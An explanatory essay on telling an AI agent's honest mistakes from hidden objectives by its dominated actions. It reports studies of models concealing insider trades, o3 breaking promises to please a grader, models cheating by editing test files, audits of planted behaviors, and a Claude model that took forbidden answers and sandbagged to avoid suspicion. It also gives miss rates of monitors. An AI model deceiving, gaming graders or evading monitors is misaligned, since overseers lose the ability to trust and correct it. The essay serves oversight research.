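Rajcic and Søgaard are also skeptical of looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were simple and the program used only their weights, not what they computed while running.

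They say many researchers would reply that goals may be elusive in theory but assuming them is still useful in practice. They are open to this, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the methods only where appropriate.

Another defense of the dominance test is that it scores actions against a goal that people have written down. Whether rewriting the shop's tax code would have cost $20 less than TaxCo does not depend on what was going on inside the agent. The problem of fine descriptions still affects the written goal, since "as cheaply as possible" could mean today or over five years, but the owner can specify which.

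The objection is stronger against the next step, inferring a hidden objective from a dominated action. But an overseer can still treat "it favors TaxCo" as a prediction. If a rival service offers an equally convenient plug-in at a lower price, an agent that favors TaxCo will still install TaxCo, and one that favors convenience will switch. If two descriptions of the agent's goal imply the same actions in every situation, an overseer who wants to know what the agent will do next doesn't need to choose between them.

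## Telling a mistake from a hidden objective

An agent may also install TaxCo because it compared the prices badly. The action is still dominated and still costs the shop $20, so inferring a hidden objective depends on the agent being competent. A jury could assume that Michael Coscia, who had watched futures markets for years, was competent. A language model may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar, so an overseer can't make the same assumption about it.

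### One choice, several explanations

Suppose again that a purchasing agent pays Alder $52 for a chair that Birch sells for $47. At least four descriptions of the agent are consistent with this purchase.

| What the agent wants | How it gets from wanting to choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest cost | Plans badly and misjudges the prices | Buys from Alder |
| Business for Alder | Plans well | Buys from Alder |
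| The highest cost | Plans well | Buys from Alder |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Buys from Alder |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, or rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

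Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they argue that the simplest pairs include useless ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and has its whole policy built in. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also makes the program barely longer. An agent that wants low costs and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants high costs and always does the opposite of what would achieve them. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

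They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions that can't be derived from behavior alone. An overseer could reasonably assume that an agent's ability to compare two prices doesn't depend on who gains. If the agent compares prices correctly for lamps and paper but fails whenever failure benefits Alder, this assumption rules out bad planning as the explanation. The assumption could be wrong, since the agent might happen to have a real blind spot for Alder's products, but without a similar assumption no record of purchases could be evidence against the agent.

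### Mistakes with nothing to gain

An overseer also needs to know how often agents take dominated actions when they have no other aim. The best evidence comes from mazes and small games, where a computer can work out the best move.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes to a goal square. The model saw a text map of the whole maze and moved one cell at a time. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times on each.

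| Wall density | Share of moves on a shortest path |
|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% |
| 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% |
| 1.0 (no alternative routes) | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell with size, from 97.3 percent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 percent in the largest. The map showed everything, so there was only one possible state of the world, and every move off a shortest path was dominated if the goal was to arrive in as few moves as possible. In the densest mazes, a third of all moves were dominated, even though the mazes contained nothing else to pursue. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the errors don't seem to come from a preference for one corner.

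Many of the wrong moves may have been right for the maze as the model represented it. Arghal and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. At most about three quarters of the reconstructed cells were correct, so some of these matches are probably due to chance.

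Seeing the maze correctly doesn't always keep an agent from making a bad move. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a fixed 9 × 9 maze with a key and a locked door, over 200 runs and 3,194 steps. They looked closely at three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model about the neighboring cells, it correctly reported that the way it had chosen was blocked. Each of these moves was wasted because it left the agent where it was, and the agent had nothing to gain by standing still.

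These three cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The researchers also asked their questions separately from the original decision, so the model may not have used the information when it chose its move.

Okcu and colleagues use a broader measure, the belief-action gap, which is how much less value the chosen action has than the best action under the model's apparent beliefs. They estimated the beliefs from the model's internal activity and the values from its choices. Reasoning reduced the average gap by less than half, from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268. At points during the reasoning, they asked the model for its preferred move and for six facts about its situation. The preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were still correct. They caution that their measurements don't identify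 the cause of each failure.

The gap also appears in larger models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The payoffs were random, and in about half of such games one action strictly dominates the other. The researchers estimated each model's prediction of the opponent's play from the model's internal activity. In about 95 percent of games, the best reply to that prediction would have had a higher payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the three, got only 34.4 percent of the way from random play to the best possible play.

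*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small card, dice and board games, with various opponents and amounts of memory. In 39 of 180 combinations, the model's moves were reliably worse than those of a player choosing at random. In these games one side's loss is the other's gain, so an investigator looking for someone who benefited from the bad moves would always find the opponent.

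### Random sampling

Language models usually write by picking each word or part of a word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely options come up. The chance of each option is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the model's score for it and T is the temperature.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the purchasing agent chooses Birch with 98 percent probability and Alder with 2 percent. Over 50 separate orders, it has a 64 percent chance of overpaying at least once, even though it rates Birch higher every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of choosing Alder on any one order drops to 0.04 percent. At a temperature of 0, the agent always chooses Birch.

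In models that reason before acting, most of the randomness comes during the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues note that by the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, which makes that probability a poor guide to how uncertain it was. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. It did so in 62.5 percent of cases even when its eventual choice had a probability of at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases. An unlucky sentence early in the reasoning can therefore lead the model to take a dominated action with apparent certainty.

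Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but can make a weak preference look like a strong one. An agent with a 51 percent chance of choosing Alder will then buy from Alder every time. An overseer who reruns an identical prompt a thousand times at zero will mostly see the same decision repeated. Kingston and colleagues found that the model made the same move in every situation in 16 of the 46 combinations they could check at temperature zero, but in only 5 at 0.2.

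### Repetition and matched tasks

Rerunning a task at a normal temperature helps separate random errors from consistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Averaging several answers reduces the variance but not the bias. In one test on science questions, averaging 10 answers cut the variance to about a tenth. If an agent overpays Alder in 1 run out of 50, the cause is probably noise. If it does so in 45 out of 50, it has a consistent tendency that needs another explanation.

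That explanation may still be an honest mistake, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity* when language models bid in second-price auctions. The highest bidder wins such an auction but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and you bid $26. If the best rival bid is $20, you pay $20 either way. If it is $28, you lose an item you could have won for $28. Bidding below your value is weakly dominated because it never helps and sometimes hurts.

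Four older models missed the right bid by $3.20 on average, mostly by bidding too low. In many of their written plans, they proposed bidding just under the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but the models applied it to the wrong kind of auction. GPT-4o stated such a plan about equally often whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Its low bids made it easier for rivals to win, so seeing it bid low repeatedly would have strengthened the suspicion that it was helping them.

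An evaluator can test the suspicion with a matched task, which resembles the suspicious one but gives the agent no opportunity to advance the hidden objective. For the purchasing agent, the comparison has to include orders on which Alder is cheaper, because if Alder always costs more, every overpayment goes to Alder, whatever the reason. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 separate orders, each seller is the more expensive one on 500.

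| Orders | Overpayments by an error-prone agent | Overpayments by an agent that favors Alder |
|---|---|---|
| 500 on which Alder costs more | 15 | 40 |
| 500 on which Birch costs more | 15 | 4 |

The error-prone agent's mistakes benefit both sellers equally. The other agent makes 40 of its 44 mistakes in Alder's favor, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million tries if each mistake were equally likely to favor either seller. It also makes fewer mistakes when Birch is the more expensive seller, so a general weakness at comparing prices can't explain its record.

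An agent that recognized the test could make deliberate mistakes in Birch's favor to look merely error-prone. But it would have to keep making them wherever the overseer might look, which would make it a worse purchasing agent and more likely to be replaced.

### Errors that lean one way

An agent's errors can favor one option even when nobody benefits. In the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues found that the models often gave the best reply a probability above 90 percent when it was named A, and a much lower probability when it was named B. When the researchers swapped the names, the models favored the option named A rather than the one that came first. An agent with this bias might well favor a seller called Alder. An overseer should test for it by renaming the sellers before looking for a commission agreement.

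Something in the task can also attract the agent. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. On an open floor, about half of random moves would bring the agent closer to any given object, so its bias toward the key was real but moderate.

In another maze, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Because it might have preferred that side anyway, the researchers also ran it in the same maze without the key. It reached the goal in 75.5 percent of runs without the key and 71.4 percent with it. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

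An agent's attraction to keys has the same form as a learned tendency to buy from Alder, since both shape the agent's actions and nobody asked for either. The difference that matters to an overseer is that nobody profits from the attraction to keys. An overseer who notices such a tendency therefore still has to check whether anyone profits from it, as a market investigator would.

### Comparing a path with each candidate goal

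Cost-based goal recognition, a method from AI planning, combines such evidence when the observer can list the goals an agent might have. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) credits Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner with a version, from 2009 and 2010, for agents that don't always take the best route. For each candidate goal, the observer finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. The more the observed actions add to the cost, the less likely the goal is, as *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) explains. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) describes a faster variant that compares the observed path plus its best completion with the best path from the start.

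Suppose an agent on an open floor has to reach an exit six cells to the east. A key lies three cells east and three cells north of the start. The agent moves north twice and then east once.

| Candidate goal | Best path from the start | Observed moves plus best completion | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 6 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 4 |
| Key | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 |

To turn the extra cost Δ into a probability, the observer can use the standard formula

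P(path | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where β is how closely the observer expects the agent to keep to the best path. The result also depends on how likely each goal seemed beforehand.

| β | Chance of this path if the goal is the exit | Chance of this path if the goal is the key | Probability of the key, starting from 50% | Probability of the key, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
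| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 81% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 97% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 50% | 99.9% | 94% |

The path is the same in every row. If β is 0, the observer expects no skill and learns nothing from the detour, but if β is 2, the same detour makes the observer strongly suspect a hidden objective that seemed unlikely before. Choosing β therefore means assuming how competent the agent is, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption can't be derived from behavior alone.

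The overseer can choose a reasonable β by running a matched task without the key and counting how often the agent makes a similar four-move detour on its way to the exit. A rate of about 12 percent would suggest a β of 0.5, and 2 percent would suggest a β of 1. This works only if the agent is as skilled with the key present as without it.

The method ranks only the goals on the observer's list. It also can't distinguish goals that lie along the same route. If the agent had started by moving three cells east, those moves would have fit a shortest route to either goal.

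### Do better models make the test more informative?

A dominated action should be stronger evidence of a hidden objective when agents make fewer honest mistakes. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a hidden objective, 90 percent of such agents take a dominated action, and an overseer flags every agent that takes one. If 5 percent of the other agents also take one by mistake, only 2 percent of the flags are correct. If 0.05 percent do, 64 percent of the flags are correct. But more capable agents may also be better at pursuing a hidden objective without visibly sacrificing the stated goal. If only 9 percent of agents with hidden objectives took a dominated action, the share of correct flags would fall to 15 percent, and the overseer would miss 91 percent of those agents.

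The auction results partly support the optimistic view. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary rules, these models' bids were off by only 3 cents on average. A bid several dollars too low would stand out if it came from one of them, but not if it came from GPT-4o.

However, a change of wording brought large errors back. When the rules described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact bids to an average error of $8.70. In 145 of its plans, most of them under this wording, it derived the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that means bidding two thirds of the item's value. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. To an overseer who saw only the bids, Claude's large, consistent errors in one direction would have looked more deliberate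 than the older models' scattered ones. The written plans revealed the misunderstanding, but plans aren't always a reliable guide, since some changes to the instructions improved the older models' bids without improving their explanations.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the model. Sobotka and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between its beliefs and its actions in games with two actions, but the gap reopened with three. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent from run to run on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In several other models, errors also became more random as the reasoning got longer.

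The agent that never made a wrong move on an open floor made one move in three wrong in the densest mazes, so a detour that would be suspicious on the open floor is ordinary in a dense maze. Competence on easy tasks therefore doesn't carry over to the long and difficult ones that people increasingly give to agents. An overseer needs the same model's error rate on equally difficult tasks with similarly worded instructions.

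## Experiments on AI models with planted goals or altered payoffs

An overseer who has ruled out a mistake still has to find the objective that explains an odd action. Researchers have studied this problem by experimenting on models. They can change an action's payoff and see whether the model's behavior changes in response, or plant an objective in a model and find out what it takes to detect it.

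### Changing what an action earns

Suppose a vendor's instructions to its purchasing agent mention a commission on sales by Alder, and the agent keeps buying from Alder. The agent could be following the commission, or something else could explain its choice, such as a habit from training. To test this, an overseer can run the agent again with instructions that put the commission on Birch's sales instead. If the agent switches to Birch, it was following the commission. If it stays with Alder, something else explains its choice.

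Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show why outputs alone aren't enough to identify a hidden objective. A program flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A researcher who counted the runs in which the program trades and then hides the trade would report a 25 percent rate of deception, although the program has no objective. If each coin landed on the incriminating side 90 percent of the time, the rate would be 81 percent.

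A trading model that always denies, whatever the payoff, produces the same record as one that always denies in order to keep its gains. To tell them apart, a researcher has to penalize denial. The first model will keep denying, while the second should start to admit what it did.

Shkolnikov names four misattributions, or ways to read too much into a deceptive output.

| Misattribution | What the researcher observes | What doesn't follow |
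|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model reports an earlier choice, or a reason for it | The choice or reason existed before the question |
| Selection | A model gives a false answer | It rated the false answer above the true one |
| Utility | A model rates a false answer above the true one | It does so because misleading someone pays |
| Emergence | A model misleads someone because it pays | The model came up with the objective or strategy itself |

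Shkolnikov tested for these errors on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, he prompted the model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain its own choice. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model named one, and its answers ranged across all ten. If the prompt had assigned it a secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent probability. An overseer who asks an agent why it bought from Alder may likewise get a reason that the agent composed after the purchase.

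The selection error concerns random sampling. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a twenty-line equipment log. Where the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The settings ruled out a false answer in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma and 449 of 480 for Qwen, so sampling settings can affect how honest a model looks.

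### A stock trader that conceals at a loss

Shkolnikov changed the payoffs in a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys the shares and profits. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the concealing answer relative to the truthful one, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

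With no money at stake, Gemma was 33 percentage points more likely to conceal the tip when Amy didn't already know about it, and Qwen was 13 points more likely. A false answer can mislead Amy only if she doesn't know the truth, so this is evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the models' answers. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones.

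To test whether a profit objective explained the concealment, Shkolnikov added the sentence "Your objective is to maximise quarterly returns" to some prompts and varied the payoff. Under one rule, the compliance department reverses the trade if Alpha's report names the inside source, so concealment keeps the gains. Under the other, it reverses the trade if the report omits the source, so concealment loses them. The table shows the added sentence's effect on concealment, in percentage points, when the questions were positively worded.

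| Model | When concealing kept the gains | When concealing forfeited the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | +12 | +3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +9 | +4 |

If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealing forfeited the gains, but it increased concealment slightly. Concealing at a loss is a dominated action for a trader who wants high returns, so an overseer might look for a hidden objective. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the models imitate the kind of trader who hides things, even when hiding lowers returns.

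Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory. The models' answers to control questions about the payoff rule, such as whether naming the source would forfeit the position's gains, fell below the required standard. A model that has misunderstood the rule can't adjust to it, so the figures don't establish that the models were indifferent to the payoff. The added sentence also had a smaller effect when concealment reduced the payoff. A test that changes an agent's payoff should include a check that the agent has understood the new one.

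The emergence error is the hardest to avoid because almost anything a model does can come from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov gave the models an objective and a reason to conceal, and in some runs also described the strategy of leaving out the source. Describing the strategy raised concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Whether a model came up with a strategy itself matters for predicting what future models will do, but it matters less to an office overpaying for chairs, since a vendor's secret instruction to favor Alder costs the office as much as a preference that arose in training.

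### What o3 did when it believed the grader disagreed with its developer

During much of a model's training, an automated grader scores its answers, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its users or developer want. Its behavior looks the same under both goals as long as the grader rewards what the users or developer want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between these goals by changing what models believed the grader rewards.

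The researchers trained a copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described the new payoff. They didn't describe it in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, which are two ways to write the same step in Python. A second copy was trained on a matching set with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

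The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite),

where R is the share of programs with feature f. For example, if 70 percent of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30 percent of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. Højmark and colleagues usually report it in log-odds, a scale that makes rare and common features easier to compare.

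The documents had to cover the preferences of both users and the grader. In early experiments with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that served its users would also have followed the grader's preference. Giving users and the grader opposing preferences also makes the grader's preferred style worse for users, which a dominance test can flag. Normally a user gets working code in either style, so the test would flag neither. Once a model has learned that users prefer for-loops, it gives up something they want whenever it writes a comprehension to please the grader.

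Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

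Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model could then keep its promise and fail a coding task, or break it and succeed. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
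|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader far more closely. However, its 87 percent rate of breaking the promise is close to its rate before it had seen any documents. The documents mainly taught it to keep promises when it believed the grader would reward that, rather than to break them. A dominance test would have missed the problem, because breaking the promise was the best way to finish the task.

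To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They attribute this error to weak training, which is plausible because the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

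A fairer test used two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. During that training, the models learned to cheat by editing the test files. Cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The method needs access to a model's training, and it doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and even then the models didn't always recall during a task what they had learned. Their o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

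### The auditing game and AuditBench

Researchers who plant an objective know what it is, so they can measure how often an investigation finds it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's researchers taught a version of Claude that the models that score AI answers have 52 biases, all invented by the researchers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to seek high scores and to conceal that goal when asked about it.

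Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its responses, and did not find it. One technique that worked was having the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only in its own role, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed the objective.

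The fourth team had to rely on the model's behavior. Adding chocolate to a recipe isn't a dominated action, since some people would like the result, and any one of the 52 biases could pass for a quirk. The objective explains all of them together, much as Michael Coscia's small orders explained his large ones. Only one team was in this position, so we can't separate the effect of limited access from that of the team's skill or luck.

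In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

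The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool. This tool had another AI write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format.

A dominance test would suit some of the planted behaviors much better than others.

| Planted behavior | An alternative that would serve the user better |
|---|---|
| Invents citations about AI safety | Cite a real source, or admit to having none |
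| Leaves exploitable flaws in reward functions it writes | Write the same function without the flaw |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data | Produce the same data without the messages |
| Flatters the user in a sensible way | None that every user would prefer |
| Leans toward Russia's interests in policy discussions | None that people of all political views would accept |

The investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user through chat alone, because these behaviors appear in ordinary responses. By contrast, one group of models was skeptical of AI regulation only when specific legislation came up. For one of these models, the investigator identified the behavior in 1 of 16 audits using chat and in 8 of 16 using a tool that picks out recognizable concepts in the model's internal activity. How often a behavior appears therefore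 seems to matter at least as much as whether it is dominated, since an overseer can't flag an invented citation, for example, if nobody asks the model for a citation.

The investigator also misread some of what it found. For example, it mistook one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for a habit of pleasing the user. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a model with no planted behavior, but AuditBench doesn't measure such false alarms because every model in it has a planted behavior.

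### Training a model to confess

Interrogation works better if the model has been trained to admit mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. In half of the exchanges, the model answers a factual question wrongly and then admits the error, while in the rest it answers correctly and confirms that it did.

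They then tested the model on four kinds of task, giving it a user's request, a hidden objective, and instructions to keep that objective secret. In control runs, the model received only the user's request. When they asked the fine-tuned model whether it had a secret objective, its answers distinguished the runs with a hidden objective from the control runs with an average F1 score of 0.98. It falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of control interrogations. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, for an F1 score of 0. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

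One of the tasks closely resembles the chair purchase. A user asks the agent to book flights for conference visitors, and the agent's hidden objective is to book only American Airlines, even though its flights are far more expensive. A second copy of GPT-4.1 read a transcript without the agent's initial instructions and private reasoning, then rated how suspicious the agent's conduct was out of 100. At every cutoff from 10 to 80, this monitor missed all the runs with the hidden objective. The same happened on two of the other three tasks.

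The agent's actions may still have been informative. Li and colleagues chose tasks that would be hard to monitor, and their monitor rated general suspiciousness. They didn't test a check that compared each booking with cheaper flights at similar times. Such a check might have worked well, and the control runs would have shown how often an agent with no hidden objective books the expensive airline anyway. But the check would have required a stated goal that included price, and price doesn't appear in Li and colleagues' summary of the user's request.

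Interrogation can reveal a hidden objective even when the agent fails to achieve it. The agents achieved their hidden objectives in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task, but the fine-tuned model confessed to its instructions whether or not it had succeeded. An overseer who looked only at results would have missed the failed attempts.

The F1 score comes from a test in which half of the runs had a hidden objective. If hidden objectives were rare, most confessions could be false, as with flags on traders. The test also stated the objective in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe an objective it picked up in training, in which case making it more honest wouldn't help.

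### Flagging agents by their actions

No published study appears to have flagged AI agents for dominated actions and measured how often the flags were right. The closest substitute is checking for actions that go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks what the company's coding agent is about to do and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous and unauthorized. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because they might mislead it into a bad decision.

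| Test data | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% | – |
| 52 real actions that went too far | – | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for several subscription plans. Auto mode's error rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (about 20 percent). Some of the missed actions never reach the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70 percent of the unauthorized actions that should reach it.

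A flag from this classifier is weak evidence of a hidden objective. Anthropic lists four reasons for a dangerous action: too much eagerness to help, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a model with goals of its own. It says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. An unauthorized action may also be the fastest way to finish the task, so it needn't be dominated. The purchase from Alder is authorized but dominated, so a classifier that checked only for authorization would let it through.

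People don't always agree on what a task authorizes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged 106 actions by office agents. They reached a clear majority on only 78 of them and chose "unsure" in almost a quarter of their ratings. When there was a clear majority, it matched the benchmark's label 92 percent of the time.

*AttriGuard* (2026), a defense against planted instructions, avoids some of these judgments by comparing an agent's action with what a "shadow" agent did on the same task. Any action that the shadow agent also took counts as harmless. This makes sense if the only threat is text on a web page that the shadow agent doesn't follow. But if both agents run on a model that learned in training to favor Alder, both will buy from Alder and the purchase will count as harmless.

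False alarms also accumulate over a long task. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to leak information. The detector caught 31 of 38 leaking actions and flagged about 5 percent of the actions in runs where the agent refused to leak. The typical run had 23 actions, so 59 percent of those refusal runs had at least one flag. That rate might be tolerable if each flag sends one action to a reviewer, but not if it shuts down the agent. False alarms would accumulate in the same way for an overseer who checked every purchase or edit for dominance.

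### Planted objectives and ones that arise in training

A planted objective can leave traces that an accidental one wouldn't. In AuditBench, the easiest group of models to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of this group. They succeeded in 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. With the text-continuation tool, investigators succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits of the easiest group, probably because the tool led the models to write something like the documents they had learned from. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, recognizable part of a model, while an objective that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out.

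Planted objectives may also conflict with the task more often than accidental ones. Researchers can instruct an agent to book the expensive airline every time. If the grader checked prices, ordinary training would tend to remove this habit because it would keep lowering the agent's score. An accidental objective is more likely to survive if it doesn't lower the score. We should therefore expect it to appear mostly when options tie under the stated goal or differ in ways that nobody scored, where a dominance test is weakest.

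Detectors that work on known examples can also fail on unfamiliar ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested classifiers and AI judges on ten kinds of hidden intention in language models' answers. Methods that performed well under controlled conditions performed far worse in a more open setting, and using larger models or reasoning models did not eliminate the difference.

The o3 experiment comes closer than the audits to testing an objective acquired by accident. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about what the grader rewarded, but o3's tendency to follow the grader came from OpenAI's training. They also cite signs of this tendency in other models. For example, an Anthropic monitor that reads internal activity detected signatures of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

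Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Submitting the worse solution looks like a dominated action but isn't one, because the better solution depended on answers the model wasn't allowed to see, and a forbidden option can't make another action dominated. The unauthorized access is clearer evidence against the model than the worse submission is.

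## Intent and standards of proof for AI agents

Prosecutors in spoofing cases have to prove what a trader intended to do. If the trader is an AI agent, it isn't obvious what would count as intent. Some computer scientists have proposed definitions of intent that could apply to software, while some lawyers would rather ask how carefully people built and used the software. An overseer who only has to decide whether to pause an agent can often act without settling that question.

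### Definitions of intent for software

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had already been doomed.

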